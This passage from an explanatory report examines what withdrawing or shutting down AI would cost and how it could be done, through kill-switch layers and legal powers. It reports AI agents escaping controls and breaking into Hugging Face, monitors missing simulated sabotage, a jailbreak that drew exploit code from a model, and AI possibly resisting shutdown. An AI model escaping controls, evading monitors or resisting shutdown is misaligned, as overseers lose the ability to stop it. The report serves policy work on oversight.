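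These doctors had used AI for only months, after learning to work without it, and longer dependence looks worse. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* describes a 2018 study of accountants who lost automated (non-AI) software after relying on it for more than a decade. They had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. The article also describes an experiment in which 52 software engineers did a coding task, half of them with an AI assistant. Those with the assistant scored 50% on a quiz about the work afterwards, compared with 67% for the others.

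AI can also help people learn skills. *Artificial intelligence-based expert trajectory guidance*, a study of surgical training, found that trainees who had practised stitching with AI guidance did better than a control group even when they worked without the guidance. The difference may be that the guidance showed trainees how to do the task, while a coding assistant can do the task for its user.

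Doctors who have worked without AI can probably relearn how to do it faster than new doctors can learn it. The American doctors in the medical association's survey seem to agree, since 70% were worried about students and trainees losing skills and only 28% about losing their own. The Polish doctors' detection rate fell even though they had regular AI-free days throughout, which are an obvious precaution against losing skills.

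### Disabled people, migrants and students

The American Foundation for the Blind's *Innovation for Access* (2026) reports that AI describes images to blind people, captions speech for deaf people and helps people who have difficulty speaking. A speech aid can use AI to generate a voice or to predict what someone is typing, which makes conversation much faster. *Innovation for Access* draws on a survey of 1,735 US adults, 1,070 of them disabled, by Silverman, Whistler and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Quagmire*.

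Researchers don't seem to have measured how people cope when these AI tools disappear, but the available substitutes give some idea. Be My Eyes connects blind people with sighted volunteers by video and also offers AI descriptions. It has one million blind and low-vision users and 10 million volunteers (Be My Eyes, 2026). The volunteers are a good fallback for checking a food label, but a worse one for reading a bank statement or a pregnancy test, which people may not want to show to a stranger. A deaf employee can book a human captioner for a conference next month, but probably not for a meeting in ten minutes.

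A withdrawal would bring disabled people some benefits as well as losses. The American Foundation for the Blind warns that AI can be inaccessible, make mistakes and treat disabled people unfairly. A disabled person might reasonably want to keep AI captions but get rid of the software that screens job applications.

Good figures on AI translation are scarce. In the American Medical Association's survey, 18% of doctors used it at work, up from 14% in 2024. Without it, a clinic would have to find an interpreter or rely on a relative, who might be a child. A migrant who gets a letter from a landlord or an immigration office may have nobody to translate it before the deadline.

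Native speakers struggle with paperwork too. People use ChatGPT to check medical bills and appeal when insurers refuse to pay, and they ask it at least 1.6 million questions about health insurance a week, according to Axios' *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* (2026). A missed appeal could cost a family far more than the few hours of work that would be counted in an economic estimate.

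Students are in a different position because they often do the work in order to learn from it. The engineers' quiz results suggest that many would learn more during a month without AI, even if their essays got worse. A student who is writing in a second language or needs captions to follow a lecture would lose much more.

### Health advice and emotional support

Many people would lose a source of health advice. In a March poll by KFF (2026), a US health research organisation, 32% of adults had asked AI about their health in the past year, and 16% had asked about their mental health. Most people have other sources, such as a web search, and 58% of those who asked about physical health followed up with a doctor.

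Losing AI would be hardest on people who can't easily see a doctor. Among those who used AI for health, 19% said a major reason was that they couldn't afford a doctor or other provider, rising to 32% of those with household incomes below $40,000. Uninsured adults were about twice as likely as insured adults to ask AI about mental health (30% and 14%). Most health conversations that Americans have with ChatGPT take place outside clinic hours, according to Fierce Healthcare's *40M people use ChatGPT to get answers to healthcare questions, OpenAI says*.

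By KFF's figures, about 16 of the 100 adults in the running example would use AI for mental health. In the poll, 58% of such users didn't follow up with a professional, so a shutdown would cut off about nine people who were getting help from AI but not from a professional. Many of them may only have looked up a symptom, and not all would need treatment. A voluntary strike should do them much less harm, because they could choose not to join.

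### The retirement of GPT-4o

OpenAI has twice withdrawn GPT-4o, a model known for its warm, flattering style, which some people had grown attached to. When OpenAI replaced it in August 2025, paying customers objected so strongly that the company reversed the decision within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire the model from ChatGPT on 13 February, and this time it went ahead with the withdrawal.

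More than 21,000 people signed a petition to save GPT-4o, and one woman told the BBC she was in tears over the "death" of her AI husband, Barry (Small, 2026, *OpenAI Just Killed the ChatGPT Model*). Others tried to build their own versions before the model was withdrawn (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*). After a general shutdown, people like them would probably be among the first to look for an open-weight model.

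OpenAI said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day. ChatGPT had about 900 million weekly users at the time, so that share could have meant several hundred thousand people. The figure also understates the model's appeal because OpenAI had restored GPT-4o only for paying subscribers, as The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) explains.

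The petition and the grief are good evidence that some people form strong attachments to a model, but not that losing it does lasting damage. No follow-up study of these users has been found. They had two weeks' notice and could switch to a newer model in the same app, but users would have neither in a shutdown without warning.

### Harms that would stop

The qualities that made people love GPT-4o may also have made it dangerous. OECD's *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits After GPT-4o AI Companion Linked to Mental Health Harms* (2026) counts eight lawsuits alleging that its overly affirming answers contributed to suicides and mental health crises. A chatbot that agrees with nearly everything could also strengthen a delusion. The lawsuits are allegations about individual cases, so they can't show how often such harm happens or whether it would have happened without AI. But withdrawal could save the life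 of someone a chatbot is harming in this way.

Bad medical advice would also become less common, though it is hard to estimate by how much. In a June poll by KFF (2026), 44% of adults weren't confident that they could tell whether health information from a chatbot was true. In another KFF poll, people who used AI or social media for health information at least weekly were more likely to believe false claims about vaccines. AI may not be the cause, because people who already distrust doctors may be more likely to use these sources. Without chatbots, some people would get the same false claims from social media.

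The evidence from hospitals is firmer. Sánchez describes software that hundreds of US hospitals used to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When researchers tested it on more than 38,000 hospital stays, it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false alarms. Switching it off would have done patients little harm and spared staff many interruptions.

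Even good software can mislead doctors when it is wrong. In an experiment that Sánchez reviews, very experienced radiologists rated 82% of breast scans correctly when a suggestion presented as coming from AI was right, but only 46% when it was wrong. The researchers had made 12 of the 40 suggestions wrong, an unrealistically high share, so the experiment doesn't measure how often doctors are misled in practice.

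Nobody yet knows whether these harms outweigh the benefits for people who use chatbots for support. A strike would give researchers a rare chance to find out, if they recruited people beforehand and compared those who stopped using chatbots with similar people who carried on. The evidence is much better for stroke scans and breast screening, and it favours keeping the AI on.

### Exempting essential uses

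Hospital strikes usually have exemptions. When British nurses went on strike in 2022 and 2023, their union agreed to keep services such as intensive care and dialysis running, because patients could wait for a routine appointment but not for dialysis. The strike still put pressure on the government. An AI strike could also exempt urgent uses and withdraw only routine ones.

| Use of AI | Fallback | Exempt it? |
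|---|---|---|
| Finding clots on stroke scans | Specialists, who may take longer | Yes, from the first day |
| Reading breast scans | Two radiologists per scan | Yes, in a strike longer than a few weeks |
| Image descriptions, captions and speech aids | Volunteers, captioners and older software | Yes, with users deciding what they need |
| Translating medical or legal information | Interpreters, where available | Yes, if no interpreter is free |
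| Emotional support | Friends, helplines and therapists | Yes, for anyone who would be unsafe without it |
| Drafting doctors' notes | Typing | No |

Exempting medical and disability uses would weaken a user strike very little. A hospital's stroke software brings the big chatbot companies little or no income, and a strike that left blind people unable to read their post would quickly lose public sympathy. Organisers couldn't check how anyone used a chatbot at home, so they would have to trust people to decide for themselves whether they were exempt. Asking for proof of disability would be intrusive and would probably drive away supporters.

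The main danger is that exemptions would grow. More than 5% of ChatGPT messages are about health care, according to Axios, and an exemption for "health" would cover someone asking about a sore knee as well as someone who can't get an appointment. Employers would find reasons to call their own uses essential. A narrower rule would exempt people who would probably suffer serious harm before a human could help, with a separate exemption for disability access. Under that rule, most people could opt out and lose only time and convenience.

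Exemptions are much harder to apply in a shutdown. The same hosted model may describe a photograph for a blind user and write an advert for someone else, so its operator would have to sort the requests or leave the model running for everyone. Sorting users by need would be harder than sorting them by nationality, which Anthropic couldn't do in June 2026.

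## Whether AI systems can technically be switched off

The operator of a hosted model can cut off all users within about a day. The US order to suspend access to Anthropic's two most capable models arrived at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June 2026, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). By the next afternoon, Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that no customer could use either model.

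That order named two models and went to one company, which obeyed it. To stop AI nationwide, a government would have to reach every company that runs a model and every copy that people have downloaded. Michael Vermeer of RAND, a US research organisation, thinks a local cutoff is "technically trivial" but a global one is "an almost impossible thing to do", according to *What even is an AI kill switch?* (Hall, 2026). The difficulty of a national shutdown would fall somewhere between the two, depending on which systems the government wanted to stop.

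### From one account to the power supply

Refineries and chemical plants have emergency systems that halt a process when conditions become dangerous. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) explains that AI could have similar switches at many levels, from a single user's internet address to an entire data centre. Each level has an "intervention owner", the party technically able to act, which may not be the company that developed the model.

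The speeds in this table are rough estimates for an owner who is willing to act.

| Action | Who can do it | Speed | What stops | What keeps running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend an account | The developer or app company | Minutes | One customer's use, including agents on that account | The model, for everyone else |
| End hosted access | Each company that sells access | Minutes to a day | Customers' use through that company | The model, for the company's own staff and agents |
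| Stop inference | Whoever operates the servers | Minutes to a day | All answers and actions from those copies | Copies on other servers |
| Cut cloud service | The cloud company | Minutes to hours | Everything the customer runs on those machines | The customer's machines elsewhere |
| Close a data centre | The site's operator | Hours | Everything in the building, AI or not | The same services at other sites |
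| Cut network links | Internet providers and the site's operator | Hours to days | Contact with the outside world | The computers inside |
| Cut grid power | The electricity company or grid operator | Minutes to days | The site, once its backup power runs out | Sites elsewhere |

When a developer ends hosted access to a model, customers get an error message, but the developer's own engineers may still be using it. Inference ends only when the servers stop running the model. Even then, the weights stay in storage, so the developer can bring the model back, as Anthropic did on 1 July.

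Stopping a model doesn't undo what it has already done. If an agent has written a program that pays suppliers every Friday, the program will keep paying them, because it is ordinary software that runs without the model.

A cloud company can stop a customer's rented computers without the customer's cooperation. But this may also take down the customer's website and databases, and the customer may rent other computers from a rival, which would keep running. Closing a data centre is even less targeted, since several companies often share a building. It may also achieve less than the government hoped, because large online services usually move their work to another site when one fails.

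Cutting the electricity is a slow and imprecise way to switch off an AI system. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) ranks it last of six escalating responses to a system that has escaped its operator's control. In two recent events, data centres lost their grid connection and kept running on backup power. A government would rarely need to cut the power if a company was willing to obey, because the company could stop its own servers.

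Cutting a data centre off from the outside world can be difficult, because it may connect through many private companies and a single missed connection can be enough to keep it online. Shutting down the whole internet would be far harder. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, counts more than 1,000 exchange points, where networks pass traffic to one another, and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. He concludes that disabling the main ones would slow internet traffic rather than stop it. It would also disrupt finance, public safety and traffic control, so a country would probably suffer much more from losing the internet than from losing AI.

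### One model in many places

Switching off GPT-4 would have meant shutting down many copies of it. In Second Thoughts' *Would We Really Shut Down A Misbehaving AI?*, the software entrepreneur Steve Newman imagines an OpenAI engineer who discovers in late 2023 that GPT-4 is dangerous. The engineer would have to turn off ChatGPT and several separate services that let other companies' software use the model. With data centres around the world, this could mean dozens of systems. Microsoft also ran GPT-4 for its own customers, so an order that reached only OpenAI would have left Microsoft's copies running. Both companies probably had experimental copies too, perhaps without a complete list of them.

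Even a small chance of failing to stop each AI system adds up when there are many of them. If a company had 40 systems and a 98% chance of stopping each one at the first attempt, it would have only about a 45% chance of stopping them all at the first attempt, assuming the failures were independent.

People can also switch a system back on by accident. Microsoft shut down its chatbot Tay in 2016, 16 hours after release, because Twitter users had taught it to produce offensive messages. A week later, Microsoft accidentally put it back online during testing. Newman therefore recommends building the off switch into the system, testing it and rehearsing its use. Eran Kahana, a research fellow at Stanford Law School, told Hall that companies "have no prayer" of making a kill switch work without the right policies.

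The developer may not be able to stop a copy of its model even if it knows the copy exists. Colgan and colleagues describe a hypothetical company that licenses a model, trains it further for its own purposes and runs it in a shared data centre where it rents space. The licence limits what the company may build and sell but gives the developer no control over the modified model or the hardware. An order to shut the model down would have to go to the company or the data centre, and the government would first need to know they were involved.

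### Finding the computers

The largest data centres are very hard to hide. Each advanced AI chip uses about as much electricity as an average American home, so a site with hundreds of thousands of chips uses as much as a small city, according to *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, from the If Anyone Builds It website, which argues for halting the development of superintelligent AI. The buildings also give off a lot of heat, need large transmission lines and are visible from satellites. A site could generate its own power, but 10,000 chips would need about one tanker of diesel a day, and people would notice the deliveries.

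The diesel figure also helps explain why cutting grid power is unreliable. By the same calculation, a site with 10,000 chips and two tankers' worth of stored fuel could run for more than a day without the grid.

Finding the biggest sites is more useful for preventing the training of new models than for stopping existing ones. Training takes far more computing power than inference. Colgan and colleagues point out that the sites able to run a model are therefore smaller, less visible and more numerous than those that could have produced it. Closing the giant data centres would stop a great deal of AI but leave many copies running at smaller sites.

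Open-weight models are the clearest example of AI systems that are hard to switch off. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) sets out a detailed plan for restricting dangerous models after release, but excludes open-source models because the restrictions would be "largely unenforceable". The developer usually doesn't know who has a copy, and anyone who has one can pass it on.

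A personal computer running one of these models uses little electricity and doesn't need an internet connection, so the power company and the internet provider have little to detect. Models that fit on a laptop are generally weaker than the best hosted ones, but they can still draft a letter or translate a document.

A government cannot enforce a domestic order on servers hosted abroad. It can tell internet providers to block a foreign chatbot's address, which would stop casual users. Others would probably use a VPN, as many people in Italy seem to have done in 2023.

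Whether AI inside other software can be switched off depends on where the model runs. If an accounting program sends its text to a hosted model, the AI feature will stop when the host stops, though the rest of the program may fail too. If the program contains its own small model, somebody has to update or remove every installed copy. Many offices won't know which kind they have. A company also can't stop an AI agent that it doesn't know it has. The US congressman Josh Gottheimer, who was promoting a bill and surely exaggerating, said in September that agents were "running loose in our networks" and that nobody could see them, according to *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* (McEachran, 2026).

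### What makes a system hard to unplug

Officials at the British Foreign Office once asked the AI researcher Oliver Sourbut whether people could simply unplug AI if it became too dangerous. In *Can't we just unplug it?*, Sourbut answers with six properties that make any system, AI or not, hard to shut down. Each comes in degrees, and enough of any one can make shutdown hard.

Two of the properties concern time. Rapidity means that a system becomes powerful or does harm faster than people can react. Imperceptibility means that people don't notice its power or harmful effects until it is too late. A low degree of one can make up for a high degree of the other, because people who see a danger early have more time to respond.

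Robustness means that a system has no single point of failure. Engineers normally regard this as good design, and they plan for someone pulling out a power cable. Dependence means that shutting the system down would harm other valuable things, which gives the people who would suffer a reason to oppose a shutdown.

The last two are defence and expansionism. A system has defence if it can deter or fend off attempts to disable it, for example through legal protection or good public relations. Expansionism is a system's tendency to copy itself or grow, as computer viruses and invasive species do. A capable AI system might itself resist being switched off.

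Robustness and dependence are already common in commercial AI because customers want reliable, useful services. O'Brien and colleagues note that Microsoft could withdraw Tay within hours, and Meta could withdraw its science model Galactica after three days, partly because other businesses hadn't had time to build on them. A chatbot with a billion users would be much harder to withdraw. Sourbut expected dependence to cause trouble first, and thought emotional attachment might matter as much as economic need. The protests over GPT-4o fit that prediction well.

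He says that planning for the side effects of a shutdown would help with dependence, and that better tools for understanding models would help with imperceptibility. He thinks faster shutdown mechanisms would help only a little with rapidity, and he says it is unclear what to do about robustness. His view on robustness seems too pessimistic for hosted models, because the same company usually controls all the backup sites and can include them in its shutdown plan. It is about right for open-weight models, because nobody controls all the copies.

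### What a government would need to be able to do

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) distinguishes three activities that a government might need the capacity to restrict: training, inference, and post-training, which is further training that adapts or improves a finished model. Only restrictions on inference would switch off AI that people already use.

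They also graded how ready the technology was for each of several dozen measures. "High" meant no technological hurdles, "medium" meant that a measure would take significant effort, and "low" meant that it had no working prototype.

| Measure | Readiness in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Tracking shipments of AI chips | High |
| Inspecting data centres | High |
| Monitoring or restricting computing at data centres | High |
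| Limiting the release of open-weight models | High |
| Moving AI chips into a few registered data centres | Medium |
| Securing model weights against theft | Medium |
| Tracking chips by means of their own hardware | Low |
| Monitoring or restricting AI through software | Low |
| Monitoring or restricting personal computers | Low |

The measures that scored well mostly involve companies and buildings that inspectors could visit, while those that scored badly would have to work on chips or computers wherever they were. Barnett and colleagues call the grades preliminary, and some may be out of date. But the researchers work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to be able to halt AI, so they had little reason to make the task look harder than it is.

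In an emergency, shutting down AI in data centres would probably be relatively straightforward. If the AI had spread widely across personal computers, a shutdown might not be technically possible at all. Circuit breakers for stock markets, power grids and supply chains could stop a failure in one place from spreading. They would also be useful if AI were withdrawn when there was no emergency.

One proposed solution is a chip that needs permission to keep working. Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, suggested to Hall that each data centre chip could expect a message from the authorities every minute and stop if none arrived. The authorities could then stop a chip without finding it, simply by no longer sending the message. But this wouldn't affect chips that companies had already bought without the feature, and a fault in the signal could shut down a hospital's AI along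 with everything else running on the chips.

The Center for a New American Security, a US think tank, proposed a similar operating licence for chips in 2024. Axios reports that versions of the technology already exist, which seems to conflict with the low grades for hardware controls. The grades are probably low because, although a chip can already check for a licence, nobody has shown that the check would withstand a determined attempt to get around it. The think tank says existing systems need strengthening against such attempts.

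### What companies were building by September 2026

AI companies have mainly been building ways to detect and stop misbehaving agents. OpenAI overhauled its process after its agents escaped their controls and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An AI monitor now reads the reasoning that agents write as they work and alerts staff if something looks dangerous. Staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

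The 30-minute rule is a good design because staff who are still unsure when time runs out have to stop the agent. According to Axios, OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the Hugging Face break-in, and its goal is for severe problems to trigger a shutdown automatically. That would be faster, but a false alarm could cut off customers before anyone checked it.

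Anthropic has concentrated on whether its monitors notice sabotage. In a test reported for Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, it ran each of 40 simulated attacks past its monitoring ten times. The monitoring caught eight attacks every time, 12 only sometimes and 20 never. The attacks were designed for the test, so the results don't show how often real misbehaviour would get through. But a company that relied on this monitoring to decide when to switch a system off could easily fail to do so when it needed to.

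Salesforce's MuleSoft, which makes software for connecting business systems, sells Agent Kill Switch, which lets a customer stop a single request, session or agent, or a whole company account. It also blocks the credentials that an agent needs to get into other software. Without access to email or payments, an agent can do much less, even if the underlying model is still running. MuleSoft claims that a stop order holds even if the agent tries to evade it, but Axios doesn't describe any independent test.

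These tools would help only a little with a nationwide shutdown. A government that wanted all chatbots off would need a complete list of where each model was running, which none of these products seems to provide. It wouldn't need to detect which chatbots were misbehaving, because it would be shutting down all of them.

### Measures short of a full shutdown

A company can often deal with a problem without switching the whole model off. The *AI Kill Switch Act*, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the biggest AI companies to maintain the technical ability to stop inference, end or suspend access, and shut a system down. Officials writing the rules would also have to consider milder steps, such as slowing a model, disabling one of its capabilities or moving its users to an earlier version.

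Slowing a model, or throttling it, usually means limiting how many requests it accepts in a given time. This affects agents much more than people. With a limit of 20 requests an hour, someone who asks a chatbot ten questions in an evening would not notice, but an agent that needed 600 requests to finish a task would take 30 hours. O'Brien and colleagues describe a hypothetical company that raises its limit, which makes agents far more useful, and some people use them for cyberattacks. The company then restores the old limit for everyone except customers it has approved in advance, such as emergency services.

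A list of approved customers could also solve part of the exemption problem. An app that describes images for blind people would probably have its own business account with the model's operator, and leaving that account open would keep the app working for all its users. Blind people who used an ordinary chatbot for the same purpose would still lose access, so they would need to know in advance which apps would stay on.

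A developer can easily disable a capability that depends on a separate tool, such as web browsing or payments, without affecting ordinary conversation. Removing something a model learned in training, such as how to write malicious software, is much harder. Further training can steer the model away from using that knowledge but usually doesn't erase it, so developers also filter the model's answers.

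Returning to an earlier model is probably the least disruptive way to withdraw a new one, if the earlier model is still ready to run. Some software built for the new model may stop working properly. The earlier model may also share the fault that caused the withdrawal, so O'Brien and colleagues include the option of removing several versions at once.

A full shutdown can be temporary or permanent. Under the bill, a company that received an emergency order would have to preserve the model's weights so that investigators could study the model and the company could restore it later. Strikers who wanted a model permanently shut down would have to demand that the company destroy the weights. Destruction would be very hard for them to verify, because a single hidden copy would be enough to restore the model.

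### A 24-hour order to stop every language model

Suppose the government in the running example gives in to the strikers. At 9 a.m. on a Monday, it orders everyone in the country to stop running language models within 24 hours. The order is lawful, the large companies obey, and other kinds of AI, such as fraud detection, can continue. No country has tried this, so the results below are estimates based on how the systems work.

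| System | By 9 a.m. on Tuesday | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots hosted by domestic developers | Stopped | A few companies control them |
| Agents and software features that use those hosted models | Stopped, some in the middle of a task | They can't work without the model |
| The same models sold through large cloud companies | Mostly stopped | A second company has to act |
| Developers' internal and experimental copies | Some still running | Lists may be incomplete |
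| Open-weight models on rented servers | Many still running | Cloud companies must work out which customers have them |
| Models on organisations' own servers | Many still running | The government must find the owners, or they must come forward |
| Chatbots hosted abroad | Still running, though harder to reach | Blocks are easy to get around |
| Models on personal computers and phones | Still running | Nobody can switch them off from outside |

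Most of the country's AI use would probably stop on the first day, because most people use a few popular hosted chatbots. The number of separate copies running would fall much less, so a government could truthfully announce that 90% of use had ended while thousands of models were still running.

The middle group would take days or weeks to switch off. Cloud companies know who rents their AI chips, but they may not know whether a customer is running a language model or a weather simulation. They could ask every customer and suspend those who didn't reply, which would be quick but would also cut off some customers who weren't running language models. Most organisations with their own servers would comply once they knew the order covered them. Inspectors could check the larger sites, but probably not every office with a powerful computer.

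Companies could use the 24 hours to reduce the disruption. Agents could stop accepting new tasks at midday on Monday and finish or hand over the ones they had started. Developers could contact hospitals and power companies first, as O'Brien and colleagues recommend for safety-critical customers, and help them move to simpler software or human staff. If every company waited until Tuesday morning and then switched its systems off, the country would get the full disruption of an unannounced shutdown.

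The government would also have to check that a shutdown had worked, and Feldgoise and colleagues recommend deciding in advance how to do this. Officials could check hosted chatbots by trying to use them. A fall in a data centre's electricity use would also be useful evidence, but weaker, because the operator might have moved the work to another site or switched the chips to another task.

The number of models on personal computers would probably rise during those 24 hours, because people who depended on a chatbot would have time to download an open-weight replacement. The government could order domestic download sites to remove the files in the first hour, but people could still get them from sites abroad or copy them from a friend's memory stick.

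## Who has legal authority to order a shutdown

In June 2026, the US government had no law for shutting down AI, so it used export controls. On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of organisations that defend computer systems could use it. Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and those on Anthropic's staff.

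American export law generally treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export, so the order could cover a Canadian using Fable 5 in Ohio. The order took effect immediately. According to Perez, Axios reported that Anthropic had 90 minutes to take the model down. Because the company couldn't sort its users by nationality, it withdrew both models for everyone.

Most customers probably lost little when Fable 5 was withdrawn. By Anthropic's count, the model had reached hundreds of millions of people, but it was only three days old, and users could go back to the company's older models. The withdrawal is therefore weak evidence of what would happen if people lost models they relied on for their work.

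### The dispute and the return of the models

Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no details of its security concern. Anthropic understood the concern to be a "jailbreak", a way of getting around a model's safeguards. Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic said less capable models, including some from its rivals, could do the same. It also argued that no company can yet make a model that resists every jailbreak, so applying this standard to everyone would halt nearly all new releases.

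Anthropic didn't object to the government having such a power, but wanted a statute with a clear and transparent process. Its account of the jailbreak is hard to check because the government hasn't published the order, its legal basis or the evidence. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in calling the risk small. According to the company, Commerce Department researchers who tested the old and new safeguards agreed that they were extremely strong.

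The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and removed the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the order. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that by then the company had trained a filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also rejected harmless programming requests more often. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* adds that the company had agreed to security commitments. One of Anthropic's published commitments was to give officials earlier access to new models for testing.

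The government got a model withdrawn without any law on shutdowns, but this method may work less well next time. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's guide, advises developers to consider whether they need controls to determine users' nationality. A company with such controls could obey an identical order and still serve every American.

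Officials can also make a request instead of issuing an order. OpenAI delayed its GPT-5.6 model that same month at the government's request, though under protest. The request was based on voluntary agreements, so a company willing to damage its relations with the government could presumably have refused.

### How often anyone stops a harmful AI system

To find out how harmful AI systems get stopped, Perez examined the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses. Perez used 80 of its 1,480 incidents to develop the method, then had two AI models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, separately classify the other 1,400 by what had stopped the system or could have stopped it. Perez resolved the models' disagreements using rules written beforehand, and excluded 187 incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm.

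In 972 of the remaining 1,213 incidents, or 80%, nothing stopped the system. A later apology, lawsuit or software fix didn't count as a stop. Of the 241 systems that did stop, companies withdrew 76 themselves, officials ordered halts to 58 and courts to 41, and platforms or cloud companies cut off 34. An automatic cutoff inside the system, which is what most people mean by a kill switch, stopped only 32.

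Perez also asked why the other 972 systems had kept running. In 340 cases someone could have stopped the system but didn't. In the remaining 632 a stop was possible in principle, but usually nobody had the legal authority to require it, even though the technology existed. For example, American courts used software called COMPAS to predict whether defendants would reoffend. Its errors and racial bias were well documented, but no institution had the job of suspending it. In other cases the technology was missing, as when a security robot in a shopping mall hit a small child it had failed to detect.

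| Incidents where a stop was possible but absent | Legal authority missing | Technology missing |
|---|---|---|
| All | 506 | 126 |
| Economic harm | 128 | 11 |
| Harm to society | 129 | 14 |
| Harm from information | 236 | 50 |
| Physical harm | 13 | 51 |
| Systems that acted with little supervision | 5 | 30 |

The pattern reverses for physical harm and for autonomous systems. A new law would therefore do more to stop a biased scoring program than a driverless car that can't recognise a hazard. The last row's implications for the AI agents people use at work are less clear, because 23 of its 30 technical gaps involved vehicles or robots and only six involved software agents.

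The headline split between 506 and 126 also depends heavily on how Perez classified deepfakes. Perez's rules counted harm from AI-made content spread through online platforms as a legal gap, even though no technology can reliably screen such content in advance. Claude cited this rule in 331 of the 506 legal cases. Reclassifying all 331 as technical gaps, an extreme assumption, would lower the legal share from 80% to 28%. When Perez reversed only the 78 cases in which the rule had settled a disagreement between the two models, the share stayed at 68% or higher.

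The two models' initial answers matched in 80% of incidents on what had stopped the system, but in only 60% on whether a stop had been feasible. Perez rechecked 24 cases on which the models had agreed, chosen because they were difficult or serious, and found that five needed changing. The database is also biased, because a system that someone stops quietly before it does any harm may never appear in it. The true share of dangerous systems that get stopped could therefore be well above 20%.

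All of these incidents involved harm or a near miss. Strikers might want to switch off systems that were working as their owners intended, and officials would probably have even less legal authority to order that.

### Powers already in force

Perez also surveyed 40 laws, standards and company policies on AI, and found binding requirements about stopping AI systems in only seven. These were the EU's AI Act, a California law on labelling AI content, two sets of Chinese rules, two Korean laws and one Vietnamese law. Only the EU Act, one of the Korean laws and the Vietnamese law provide for stopping a system that is already running. The others mostly provide for suspending a service or ending somebody's right to use it.

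| Place | Who can act | When | What stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Commerce Department | It applies export controls | Foreigners' access |
| EU, high-risk systems | The organisation using the system | It has reason to think the system presents a risk | Its own use |
| EU, general-purpose models | European Commission | It is enforcing the AI Act | The model's availability in the EU |
| China | Regulators | A provider refuses to correct a breach, or the case is serious | The service |
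| Korea | Head of any central government agency | People face imminent harm to life or body | The system |
| Vietnam | State agencies | After a serious incident, if necessary | The system |

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to have a stop button or something similar. The person who may press it works for the organisation using the system, and no public authority can order that person to press it. Under Article 26, an employer would have to suspend its use of a hiring system if it had reason to think the system posed a risk even when used correctly. These duties don't apply yet, because an amendment postponed the Act's high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

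Article 93 matters more for chatbots because it lets the European Commission require the developer of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This is probably the nearest thing in any democracy to a standing legal power to take a chatbot's model off the market. But the Commission can use it only to enforce the Act, so even a large protest would not be enough without evidence about the model. The Commission also has no control over copies outside the EU.

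Korea has had a more direct power since 2020. The head of any central government agency can ask a developer, provider or user to activate an "emergency shutdown" to protect people from imminent harm, and the recipient must comply unless it has a good reason not to. No single agency is in charge, so several could act at once, or each could wait for another. A newer Korean law, in force since January 2026, lets the science minister order a company to stop violating its safety duties, but only after an investigation.

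Vietnam divides the responsibilities most clearly. After a serious incident, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system, and state agencies can also require a suspension or recall. The authorities can also suspend an older system that doesn't yet have to comply with the law if they think it could cause serious harm, even before it has done so.

China's rules are mainly about controlling information. A provider that finds illegal content must stop its system from generating it, and regulators can suspend the service if the provider won't correct the problem. Since July 2026, companies offering human-like AI companions have also had to limit or stop the service if they discover a major security threat. Regulators can fine a company up to 100,000 yuan for a breach, or up to 200,000 if the breach has harmed people's lives or health. These sums are trivial for a large company,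 but Chinese officials probably have more power than the written rules give them, because they have so much other influence over business.

The United States has no comparable federal law. An executive order signed in June 2026 asks officials to design a voluntary scheme for testing new models, and rules out mandatory licensing under that scheme. California and New York make developers report dangerous incidents, including a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, but neither state lets the official who reads the report stop the model. California's labelling law does require a provider to cancel a customer's licence within 96 hours of discovering that the customer has disabled the labels, but the model keeps running for everyone else.

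American agencies can sometimes use older laws to act against AI systems. In 2021, the Federal Trade Commission made the photo company Everalbum delete face-recognition models trained on customers' pictures without proper consent. The order relied on the company's sworn statement that it had deleted them. A 1930s law also lets the president close wire communication facilities during a war or threat of war. Lawyers have long argued over whether this power covers the internet, and a peaceful strike would be a very poor reason to use it.

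### Britain's argument over a kill switch

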